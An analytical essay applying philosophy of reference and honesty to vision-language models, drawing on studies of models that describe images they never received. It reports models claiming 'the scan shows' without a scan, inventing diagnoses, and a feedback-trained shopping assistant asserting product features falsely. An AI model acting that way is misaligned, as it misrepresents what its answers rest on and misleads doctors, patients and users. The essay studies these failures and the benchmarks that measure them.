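If we count only what the supplied scan shows, there is no nodule to count and the claim is false. P. F. Strawson objected to Russell that a speaker who uses a phrase like "the nodule" takes the object's existence for granted and does not assert it, so if there is no object, the question of truth does not arise. Evans went further about demonstratives, arguing that someone who hallucinates an object and thinks "that is green" has not had a complete thought of the kind they think they have had.

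Strawson's answer seems better for mirages. Suppose the model had written "There are no nodules" instead. No scan was supplied, so no supplied scan shows a nodule, and Russell's approach would count this report as correct but the original one as an error. Strawson's answer treats the two invented reports alike, because both have the same defect that there is nothing for them to be about.

When an image is missing, what the model's words refer to depends largely on why it is missing. If a doctor forgot to attach a real patient's scan, "the left lung" may refer to that patient's lung through the doctor's question, as in Chalmers's example. The model's report is then true or false of the patient, and could be true by luck. If a researcher made up the question for a test and there is no patient, there is no lung for the phrase to refer to. If the image is blank rather than missing, "This image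 shows a nodule" is false, because there is an image and it shows no nodule.

### The picture or the thing in it

Even when there is an image, a statement can be about the picture or the thing photographed. "It is blurry" is normally about the picture, and "It is ripe" about the banana. "It is yellow" could be about either, and it can be true of one but not the other, as with the green banana that looks yellow in a photograph taken in warm evening light.

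In "Transparent Pictures" (1984), Kendall Walton argued that we see things through photographs, as we do through mirrors and telescopes. Someone who looks at an old photograph of their great-grandfather sees him, though indirectly. A painting differs because what it shows depends on what the painter believed was there. On this view, a statement made by looking at a photograph can be about the thing photographed. That suits medicine, since a doctor who asks about an X-ray wants to know about the patient at the time it was taken.

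Walton also considered a machine that responds to light from a scene by printing a description of it, which is close to what a camera and a vision-language model do together. The description depends on the scene without depending on anyone's beliefs about it, but Walton denied that we see the scene through it. One reason is that reading a description leads to different mistakes than looking at the scene. A reader may mistake the word "house" for "hearse", while someone looking at a house is more likely to mistake it for a barn. So a user doesn't see the banana through a model's answer, even if the photograph is transparent in Walton's sense.

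The choice matters when an image has been edited. Suppose a researcher photographs a yellow banana, recolours it green in the image and asks "What colour is the banana?" The answer "yellow" is true if the question is about the banana that was photographed, but false if it is about what the picture now shows. In tests of this kind, the question is meant to be about the picture, so the researcher should make that explicit, for example by asking "What colour is the banana in this image?" If the image was generated, the question can only be about the picture, because there was no real banana.

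### What a box can show

A model that can mark "the banana on the left" seems to show us what it is referring to. Researchers usually score such a box by comparing it with a box drawn by a person:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area covered by either box}}$$

Benchmarks for locating objects in images often score a model's box by dividing its overlap with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover, and count 0.5 or more as correct. If the correct box around a banana is 120 pixels wide and 100 high, and the model's box is the same size but 40 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 8,000 square pixels and the total area is 16,000. The score is 0.5, so the model's box passes although it misses a third of the correct box.

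A model can draw a correct box by guessing. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a large box in the middle will often be counted as correct. An image with two similar bananas is a harder test, because the model has to use the phrase to choose between them. Another test is to ask for a banana when the image has none, since a model that has learned always to draw a box will draw one anyway.

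Kaplan noticed that pointing doesn't fully determine what someone is referring to. When he pointed at his son, he also pointed at the boy's jacket, a button on it and the dog behind him. A box around a banana also contains its peel, maybe a sticker, and some of the table, so we need the accompanying phrase to tell which of these the box marks. The box gives a position in the picture, so it can't show whether the model's words refer to the picture or the fruit.

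No single task is likely to establish reference. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* points out that we can't inspect other people's minds for a link between word and object either. We judge what they refer to from how they distinguish cases, accept corrections and return to the same topic later. We could ask a vision-language model to draw a box around the left banana, name its colour, and find the same banana in a second photograph taken from another angle. We could then change the colour of each banana in turn. If the model's colour word changes when we recolour the left banana but not when we recolour the right one, the box and the colour word are about the same banana.

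## What would it take for a statement about an image to be honest?

Suppose a doctor gives a vision-language model an X-ray of a patient's wrist, and the model says, "The scan shows a fracture." The statement is true if the wrist is fractured and the fracture is visible in the X-ray. It is grounded if it has the right relation to the X-ray, whether we understand that relation as causal, informational or representational. Honesty instead concerns how a statement relates to what the speaker believes, and what the speaker leads the listener to think.

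### True, grounded and honest answers

A statement can have some of these three properties and lack others. Children's bones have growth plates, bands of cartilage that can look like a break on an X-ray. If a model mistakes one for a fracture, its answer is false, but it may be grounded in the representational sense, and it may be an honest mistake of the kind people often make. If the scan fails to load and the model answers, "I can't open the scan, but a fracture is likely after a fall like this," the answer is honest and may well be right about the wrist, but it isn't grounded in the scan.

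A dishonest statement can be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) takes an example from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre. To mislead his interrogators, a prisoner says that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is somewhere else. By chance the comrade is in the cemetery, and the guards find him. On the traditional definition of lying, the prisoner lied.

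A dishonest statement can also be grounded, at least in two of the three senses. Suppose a model detects every fracture correctly and always reports the opposite. Its answers depend entirely on the X-rays and carry as much information as a perfect model's, since anyone who knew about the reversal could work out the truth from each one. The model would therefore get a perfect score on a test that measured only causal dependence or mutual information.

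### What "the scan shows" adds

"There is a fracture" is about the patient's wrist, while "The scan shows a fracture" is about the scan. The second statement can be false even if the wrist is broken, because a fine fracture may not appear on the first X-ray. A speaker who says it normally also conveys that the information came from the scan. This is a claim of basis, a claim about where a statement comes from.

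Grice suggested a way to tell what a speaker merely implies from what the words mean. A speaker can cancel an implication without contradiction. A doctor can say, "The scan shows a fracture, though I haven't looked at it yet; the radiologist told me." But a doctor who says, "I can see a fracture on the scan, though I haven't looked at it," is contradicting herself. By saying "the scan shows a fracture," she only implies that she has looked, while by saying "I can see a fracture on the scan," she asserts it.

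"I can see that the wrist is broken" makes an even stronger claim. In a 1969 book, Dretske distinguished seeing a thing from seeing that something is the case. A patient may see the thin dark line on the X-ray without seeing that the bone is broken, whereas a radiologist looking at the same line can see that it is. Nobody can see that a healthy bone is broken, although they may think they can. A model is more like the patient than the radiologist if it processes the pixels of the fracture but, because the question mentioned a fall, would have reported a fracture even if the image hadn't shown one.

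Aikhenvald (2015) describes languages whose grammar requires speakers to mark how they know what they are saying. In Tariana, a North Arawak language, "the dog bit the man" needs a suffix showing whether the speaker saw the event, heard it, assumed it or was told about it. Linguists call such markers evidentials. Aikhenvald contrasts them with optional English phrases such as "they say" and "I hear that". A Tariana speaker who had only been told about the bite but used the suffix for events they had seen would misstate their source, even if the dog did bite the man.

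These languages distinguish sources that correspond quite well to the possible bases of a model's answer. According to Aikhenvald, a speaker may have seen something, inferred it from visual evidence, inferred it from common sense or heard it from another person. A model that calls a banana yellow may likewise have read the colour from the photograph, inferred it from the fruit's shape, relied on its prior or copied it from a caption. If a model reports a fracture because the X-ray shows a plaster cast, it has inferred the fracture from visual evidence, and saying "I can see a fracture" would hide this.

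Claims about what a statement is based on matter because listeners often can't check the statement for themselves. On one view of testimony, speakers pass on their own knowledge, so they must believe what they say. Jennifer Lackey's counterexample is a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because the job requires it. The pupils still seem to learn about evolution from this teacher. If so, a doctor could learn about a fracture from a model that has no beliefs, provided its statements depend reliably on the scans.

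The doctor would still need to know whether the model based its report on the scan. Suppose the patient's fall puts the probability of a fracture at 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the model reads the scan, and reports a fracture for 90% of broken wrists and 10% of healthy ones, its report of a fracture multiplies the odds by 9, to 13.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.93. If the model only guesses from the mention of a fall, the probability stays at 0.6. A doctor who wrongly believes the report is based on the scan therefore counts the fall twice and is far too confident, even if there turns out to be a fracture.

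### What makes a belief rest on one reason and not another

To judge a claim of basis, we need to know what makes an answer based on one thing and not another. Philosophers have studied this question for beliefs, and they call the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the basing relation. In an example from *Epistemic Reasons II*, Bobby thinks he will see an old friend again because he read it in a fortune cookie. The reason is poor, but he does hold the belief for that reason. Jessie has beliefs caused by a brain lesion. The lesion explains why she has them, but it isn't her reason for holding them.

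Most accounts are causal, meaning that the reason must produce the belief or sustain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives an example from Alvin Plantinga that again raises the problem of deviant causal chains. Someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets flustered, drops a cup of tea and scalds a leg. The belief that Sylvia is there helped cause the belief that the leg hurts, but it is not the person's reason for believing that the leg hurts.

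Kevin McCain's solution is to count only direct causes, and to require that a person's reasons would together be enough for the belief if all its other direct causes were absent. In the earlier example, the prior contributes 3 to the score for "yellow" and the image of a yellow banana contributes 2. The probability of "yellow" would still be 0.88 without the prior and 0.95 without the image, so if we treat both as direct causes, the answer rests on each. With a green banana, the image contributes −2, so "yellow" rests on the prior alone.

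The restriction to direct causes is awkward, however, because a photograph affects the answer only through many layers of computation. Strictly, the answer would be based on the last internal state before it. McCain accepts a similar result for people, that the conclusion of a long chain of reasoning depends on the first premises but is not based on them. A claim such as "the scan shows" seems to require only that the answer depend on the scan through a suitable series of steps.

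Keith Lehrer argued that a reason doesn't have to cause the belief it supports. He imagined a superstitious lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders. A card reading convinces the lawyer that his client is innocent of the eighth. He then finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. But everyone wants the eighth murder solved so badly that the argument alone could not convince even the lawyer, and only his faith in the cards keeps him believing. Lehrer thought the argument could still give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, arguing that a belief held only because of the cards is not justified.

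Doxastic accounts support Lehrer, because on these accounts a belief rests on a reason if the person believes it to be a good reason for that belief. But suppose a cult leader tells a follower that the follower's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and the follower accepts this. That doesn't mean all his other beliefs now rest on his belief in God. Similarly, if a developer tells a model "Base your answers only on the image", the model may begin every answer with "Based on the image" without any change in what the answers depend on.

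*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) mentions two more accounts of when a belief rests on a reason. On one, the person would be disposed to revise the belief on losing that reason. On the other, the person would give that reason in defence of the belief. The second would be a bad guide for language models, which can produce a fluent defence of almost any answer. Suppose a model copies "wrist fracture" from a referral note into its report. When the doctor asks for reasons, the model correctly describes the dark line on the X-ray. That defence would make the scan the basis of the report, but with the same note and a healthy wrist, the model would still have reported a fracture. The doctor wants to know what produced the report, so a causal account is better here.

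### Lying and misleading

On the traditional definition, a person lies when they tell someone something they believe is false, intending that person to believe it. The statement can still be a lie if it turns out to be true, as Sartre's prisoner shows, or if the listener doesn't believe it.

Jennifer Saul's definition of lying, set out in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), doesn't require an intention to deceive. Leaving aside slips of the tongue, irony and other figures of speech, Saul holds that people lie if they say something they believe to be false in a context where they take themselves to be guaranteeing its truth. For example, a frightened witness might deny having seen a murder, although everyone in court knows that a security camera recorded the witness watching it. The witness can't hope to deceive anyone, but many people would call the denial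 a lie. A medical report seems to carry such a guarantee, so to judge on this definition whether a model had lied in one, we would have to decide what it believed but not whether it intended to deceive.

Misleading differs from lying because a speaker can mislead with a true statement. When Bill Clinton said of Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship," his statement may have been strictly true because it was in the present tense, but it suggested that there had never been one. Saul argues that misleading someone is not in general morally better than lying to them.

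A model can imply or state a false basis for its answer. If a doctor asks "What does the scan show?" and the model copies "A fracture" from the referral note, the answer may be true, but it implies that the model read the scan. If the model adds "I can see the fracture line clearly", it states the false basis outright. That statement is a lie if the model believes it is false.

A definition of dishonesty that covered only lies could miss a model's invented report on an image nobody supplied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a beggar with no children who says "All my children need medical attention." If he thinks the statement is neither true nor false because he has no children, then he doesn't believe it to be false. He therefore isn't lying under the traditional definition, though he is still trying to deceive. A model that describes the nodule in a scan it never received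 is in the same position if Strawson was right that such sentences are neither true nor false.

### Indifference to truth

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) describes bullshitters as speakers who don't care whether what they say is true, unlike liars, who pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. Frankfurt held that a bullshitter need not mislead anyone about the facts or about his own beliefs. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." A statement that misrepresents its basis fits this description closely. For example, a model that guesses that a wrist is fractured and writes "the scan shows" may be right about the fracture, but it presents a guess as an observation.

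In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output, whether true or false, is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, because the system produces likely text without concern for truth. They distinguished hard bullshit, where the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what they are doing, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They argued that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, and might also produce the hard kind if its designed function of sounding like a normal speaker counts as an intention.

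Routledge replies in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025) that indifference to truth is not enough to make a statement bullshit. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to the truth of the lines but is not bullshitting, because the actor has no ulterior motive. Routledge also denies that the models are indifferent. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it still helps us find north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. In a longer article, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), Routledge argues that earlier replies to Hicks and his co-authors answered their case only in part or not on its own terms.

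We could also keep the accusation but narrow it, and say that a system bullshits when it answers a factual question without any process that checks whether the answer is true. Looking something up in a reliable source would then be enough to avoid bullshitting. The advantage of this definition is that we don't have to attribute a careless attitude to software.

The general accusation of indifference to truth seems too broad for vision-language models. If a model's answer changes from "yellow" to "green" when the banana does, the answer depends on the banana's colour in every sense that matters to the user. The accusation is fair if the same model answers "yellow" whatever the photograph shows. Routledge's compass does not help in that case, because an accurate prior about bananas does not show what colour this one is. Whether a model is indifferent to truth can therefore vary from one statement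 to the next.

### Can a model believe what it says?

Lying requires a belief that the speaker contradicts, and on most views sincerity requires a belief too. Some writers, including Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, deny that AI systems have beliefs in any meaningful sense. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, instead treat a model's internal estimate of whether a statement is true as its effective belief, and whatever outcome the model prioritises as its effective intent.

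To estimate the belief, they put the statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and record the probability $p$ it gives to the answer "true". They then record whether the model claims in its ordinary response that the statement is true ($y = 1$) or false ($y = 0$). Their Bullshit Index measures how weakly the claims are related to the beliefs over many statements:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

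where $r$ is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model gives the statement "this wrist is broken" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 for four X-rays. If it reports fractures in the first two only, $r$ is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it reports fractures in the last two only, $r$ is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01, because a consistent liar pays close attention to its beliefs. If it reports fractures in the first and the last, $r$ is 0 and the index is 1. The index has no value for a model that reports a fracture every time, since there is then no variation in its claims to correlate with anything.

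Liang and colleagues also studied a shopping assistant that had private information about whether the cheapest product had a feature the user wanted. Before training on human feedback, one version of the model claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where it did not, and in 20.9% of cases where the information was missing. After training for users' immediate satisfaction, these figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. The researchers concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

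Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. For each fact, they ask the model neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They also give it a prompt that pressures it to say something false, such as a request to draft a press statement. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, they count it as a lie. If the neutral answers disagree, they count the model as having no belief. They build the intention to deceive into the prompts and do not test for it separately.

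This procedure separates honesty from accuracy, because a statement can match a model's belief and still be false. Among the models Ren and colleagues tested, those trained with more computation were more accurate but, if anything, less honest.

We could adapt either method to images. A researcher could ask neutrally whether an X-ray shows a fracture, then ask again under pressure, mentioning that the surgeon has already booked an operation. But both methods compare a model's claims with its other answers rather than with the image. A model that always answers "yellow" about bananas will do so with or without pressure, and a model that invents the same nodule whenever it is asked about a missing scan will also be consistent. Both models would count as sincere, even though their claims to have seen something are false.

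### Definitions that do without belief

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, base their definition of honesty on questions that the image can't answer. Some depend on outside knowledge, such as why the elephants in a photograph have gathered at the water. Others assume something that the image contradicts, ask for a subjective or philosophical judgement, or are too vague, as when a question refers to "the thing" and nothing in the picture stands out. An honest model recognises that it can't answer reliably and declines. If $N$ is the number of questions and $N_{\text{IDK}}$ the number of responses that refuse, directly or by expressing uncertainty, the main measure is

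$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{N_{\text{IDK}}}{N}.$$

Zhu and colleagues distinguish this from hallucination, which concerns whether the content of an answer is correct. Their measure doesn't require the model to have beliefs, and it rightly penalizes an invented explanation of what the elephants are doing. But a model that refused every question would get a perfect score, so they also rate how reasonable the refusals are and how helpful the responses are. A model can also be honest without refusing. If it says "I can't tell from the picture, but elephants often gather to drink", it discloses that it is guessing, and a user could still learn something. Offering an opinion on whether a scene evokes the connectedness of living things isn't obviously dishonest either.

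OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as a response to the user that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. "Internal reasoning" includes the text a reasoning model writes before it answers. If the model writes there that no chart is attached and guesses that sales probably rose, then answers "The chart shows that sales rose", the answer misrepresents its reasoning. An answer that gives the same guess but admits the chart is missing does not.

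The reference to actions is needed too. Suppose the model's reasoning describes an imaginary chart in detail and never mentions that the chart is missing. The answer then matches the reasoning, but "the chart shows" still implies that the model examined a chart, which it did not. Of these definitions, OpenAI's comes closest to treating a false claim about the basis for an answer as a fault in itself, whether or not the claim about sales is true. It is easiest to apply when there is no image, because the model cannot have examined one. OpenAI's own test creates this situation by removing the images from a set of questions about charts.

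## What do tests that take the image away show?

Early tests for invented image content left the image in place and counted mistakes. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), Rohrbach and colleagues introduced a score called CHAIR, which compares the objects a caption mentions with those that human annotators recorded for the picture:

$$\text{CHAIR} = \frac{\text{objects mentioned that are not in the image}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

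A caption that mentions a stove, a sink, a fridge and a kettle scores 0.25 if only the kettle is missing from the photograph. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li et al., 2023) introduced POPE, which uses yes-or-no questions instead, such as "Is there a kettle in the image?" Half of the questions are about absent objects. In the hardest version, the absent objects are ones that often appear with those in the picture.

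Both methods score whether a statement is true, not what it is based on. Most kitchens have a sink, so a model that mentions one because of its prior will usually be right. POPE's hardest questions make guessing less accurate, but a correct "yes" can still be a guess. A missing-image test avoids this problem because a statement can't be based on an image that isn't there.

### Describing images that nobody supplied

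In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 open-ended questions about images to leading models without providing any images. The researchers wrote the set, Phantom-0, with ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates, floor plans and birds. The only instruction they added was "Answer based on the image", for a few questions that might otherwise seem general, such as one about the phase of the moon. They then used GPT-5 to judge whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

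The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had mirage rates above 60% on average. Their answers were often very specific. For example, Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify a celestial object, GPT-4.1 answered Saturn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 the Moon and Gemini-3-Pro Mars, citing details such as rings, craters and a polar ice cap.

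Small changes to the prompt made a large difference. When the researchers added "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models had mirage rates of 90 to 100%. Developers often use instructions like this to improve accuracy, but here it implied that there was something to look at. The same models acknowledged a missing image more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interfaces. That difference disappeared when the prompt stated that there was one attachment.

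The mirage rate doesn't quite match the definition of a mirage. The judge did not check whether a response described anything visual, so a confident answer from general knowledge would count as a mirage. "This may be a fracture" would not count, because it expresses uncertainty, even though it suggests the model is looking at an X-ray. The rate could therefore be too high or too low.

The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The researchers told the model that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, so the results show what might happen when an upload fails unnoticed, not how often the model would invent a disease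 in general. Uploads do fail, and a patient given such a diagnosis would have no way to tell that the model had never received the image.

### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six established benchmarks. Three were medical: VQA-RAD for radiology, MicroVQA for microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM for medicine in general. The other three, MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME, covered academic subjects and video. For each of four models, the researchers calculated

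$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%.$$

On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

These scores don't correct for lucky guesses. VQA-RAD has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that got 70% right with the scans would have a mirage score of about 71% even if it guessed at random without them. We can correct for this by subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from the accuracies with and without images. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions correctly without images, or 47.9%, and 76.0% with them, which gives a mirage score of 63%. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get 25% right, and the corrected score is 22.9 divided by 51.0, or 45%. That is still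 high, especially since MMMU-Pro was built by removing questions that text-only models could answer.

The paper reports that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them, which is equivalent to a mirage score above 50%. However, counts later in the paper suggest two exceptions. Gemini-3-Pro answered 32.1% of MicroVQA and 37.9% of MedXpertQA-MM correctly without images, compared with 68.8% and 77.8% with them, so its mirage scores were 47% and 49%. It was also the most accurate of the three models in that comparison with images.

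To test how well a model could do on a benchmark without seeing its images, the researchers trained a small text-only model (3 billion parameters) on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On questions held back from training, it scored higher than all the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

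The small model had learned the patterns of one benchmark from 100,000 examples, which the radiologists had not had, so the result doesn't mean that it was better than a radiologist at diagnosis. Its answers still carried information about X-rays it never received, because the wording of the questions and options was related to what the X-rays showed. In this way they were like the answers of a model that copies a caption.

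### Telling the model that the image is missing

To find questions that don't need an image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. The model scored lower on all three than when they asked the same questions without mentioning the missing image. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did better without the notice in 23, worse in five and equally well in two. Designers who use this method may therefore keep questions that a model can answer without the image.

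The researchers suggest that GPT-5.1 works in two ways. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the question. Otherwise, it answers as if an image were present and also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark. In a separate experiment, naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images. This suggests that the model had learned how particular benchmarks are written, or had seen some of their questions in training.

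The fall in accuracy may have a simpler explanation. The added text also required GPT-5.1 to write down its reason and conflicted with an earlier instruction to answer from the provided image. Either change could have affected accuracy, and the experiment did not test them separately.

The result also makes the prior harder to define, because GPT-5.1's answers without an image differed depending on whether the prompt mentioned that the image was missing. A researcher who wants to compare an answer with the prior has to choose one of the two prompts. The one that doesn't mention the missing image seems better, since it differs from the normal prompt only in lacking the image.

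### Removing the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for making existing benchmarks depend more on images. They first ask every question of each model without its image, then remove any question that at least one model answered correctly. Finally, they test the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. This removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77.0% of MicroVQA. The table gives accuracy with images before and after:

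| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro switched ranks between the full and cleaned versions of the first two benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 led by eight percentage points on the full version but trailed by about one on the cleaned version.

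We can't conclude from the share of questions removed that three quarters of these benchmarks' questions are answerable from text, because models can guess some answers correctly. Suppose every question needed its image, and three models guessed at random among four options. All three would get a question wrong with probability 0.75³, or about 0.42, so the method would still remove about 58% of the questions.

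Random guessing wouldn't explain the fall in accuracy, though, because lucky guesses would be spread evenly over easy and hard questions, and removing them should leave the models' scores with images about the same. One likely reason is that questions with clues in the text are also easier when the image is there. Another is that the method keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image, so a model's prior will often favor a wrong option. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, slightly below the 20% expected from random choice among five options. A cleaned benchmark partly tests whether a model can use the image to overcome a mistaken prior, which is harder than reading an image when the prior is neutral.

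The researchers acknowledge that B-Clean depends on which models are compared and may leave in some questions that a model could answer without the image. They recommend it only for ranking those models, not for measuring how well any of them reads images.

### Training a model to admit that the image is missing

OpenAI had tested for this failure in August 2025, some months before the Stanford study. While training gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, the company gave the model tasks that it couldn't complete and rewarded it for saying so. In some tasks, a browsing tool returned errors. In others, the request lacked important content, such as the image a question was about. OpenAI then removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and measured how often the responses were deceptive. The rate was 87% for the earlier model o3 and 9% for gpt-5-thinking.

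The training probably accounts for much of this large improvement, although the two models also differed in other ways. But the test closely resembled the training, and results improved much less on AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable questions. On that benchmark, gpt-5-thinking declined to answer 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3. The model seems to have learned to report a missing chart without becoming much better at recognising unanswerable questions in general.

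The 9% figure also looks hard to reconcile with the results for Phantom-0, where GPT-5 was one of the models whose mirage rates averaged above 60%. Several differences could explain the gap. The 9% is for questions about charts, while Phantom-0 covers 20 categories, including X-rays, paintings and handwritten notes. OpenAI tested the reasoning version, whereas Asadi and colleagues tested models at more than one reasoning setting. The 60% is an average across models, so GPT-5's own rate may have been lower.

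The tests also count different things. Suppose a model gives 100 responses to questions with missing images. In 40 it says that there is no image, in 20 it gives a hedged answer without mentioning the problem, and in 40 it confidently describes an image. In ten of the confident descriptions, the model notes in its reasoning that the image is missing before it answers. The mirage rate, which counts the confident descriptions, is 40%. A test that counts every attempt to answer would give 60%. A grader who counted only answers that contradict the model's own reasoning would give 10%. OpenAI's definition of deception is broader, since it also covers false claims about actions, such as having examined a chart.

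I think narrow training is the most interesting of these explanations. A model that has learned to look for signs that a chart is missing may not do the same for a missing photograph of a skin lesion. We could measure how much of the gap is due to narrow training by running one version of GPT-5 on both sets of questions and grading all the responses by both methods.

### Later models

The improvement did not last through the next releases. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports how often models attempt to answer CharXiv questions with no image. GPT-5.1 attempted an answer about 34% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 88.8% of the time. OpenAI found that some prompts had strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", which GPT-5.2 followed instead of declining. With more lenient rules, its rate fell to 54%.

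The strict rules therefore explain only part of the increase. They made almost no difference to GPT-5.1, which attempted an answer in 34.3% of cases with them and 34.1% without. The gap between the two models was 54.5 percentage points under strict rules and about 20 under lenient ones. The earlier 9% for gpt-5-thinking may not be directly comparable, because OpenAI described it as the share of deceptive responses, not of attempted answers.

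A bare number is also a difficult case for a definition of honesty. If a user asks how many bars a chart has and demands only an integer, but the image is missing, the reply "7" doesn't state that the model examined a chart. It still implies this, because the user has no reason to suspect a guess. The model can't disclose that the image is missing without breaking the format. Breaking it seems clearly better when a person will read the reply, but a developer whose program expects an integer might prefer an agreed error value.

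GPT-5.2 did better when OpenAI monitored its reasoning in a large sample of ordinary traffic before release. OpenAI found deception in 1.6% of cases, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. This is compatible with the results of the missing-image test, because a failure that is frequent when images are missing may barely affect the average over ordinary conversations.

OpenAI has since relied more on other tests. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) assess deception using prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. The sections on vision, hallucinations and deception in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give no figure for missing images. In the closest test there, the model is given questions that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra failed to mention the missing tool in 1.6%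 of its final answers, compared with 77.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is encouraging, but a failed search differs from a missing image, and a model may have learned to report only one of them. The high rate for GPT-5.6 Sol also suggests that a solved problem can return. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had failure rates of about 9% on an earlier test with broken browsing tools, although the two tests may not be equally difficult.

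Anthropic uses a broader category that is not limited to missing images. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content in 93.8% of cases, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 93.8% is not a mirage rate for images, because a missing attachment can also be a document or a table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also includes an evaluation of "missing-context hallucinations".

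### When the image is there but doesn't help

A model could do well on all these tests just by checking whether an image is attached. That check doesn't help on MoHoBench, Zhu and colleagues' honesty test, because every question comes with an image but can't be answered from it. The researchers tried more than 12,000 such questions on 28 models, and most of the models often answered when they should have declined. To do better, a model would have to compare the question with what is in the image.

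In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), accuracy barely fell when the researchers dropped many of the image tokens, but it fell to near chance when they removed the whole image. The second result shows that the models needed the image, so the small drop in the first test doesn't mean they were ignoring it.

One explanation is that neighbouring image tokens carry much of the same information. Suppose a banana covers 50 of a photograph's 576 tokens, and we drop three quarters of the tokens at random. On average, 12 or 13 of the banana's tokens will remain, and the chance that none remain is less than one in a million. Because the encoder mixes information across the picture, even tokens from the table may carry some information about the banana. If an answer stays the same after some tokens are removed, this shows only that the remaining tokens were enough.

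The fall to near chance also contrasts with the Stanford results, where models kept most of their accuracy without images. How much accuracy a model loses depends heavily on the questions. If the questions contain few clues to their answers, the loss will be large, even for a model that often follows its prior when it has one.

### What a missing image cannot show

In places, Asadi and colleagues conclude more than a missing-image test can show. They call the accuracy a model reaches without images the "non-visual component" of its normal performance. This assumes that if a model can answer a question without the image, it also answers without using the image when the image is present. They don't claim that models never use images, and they say that finding out how mirages arise will require experiments on the models' internal workings.

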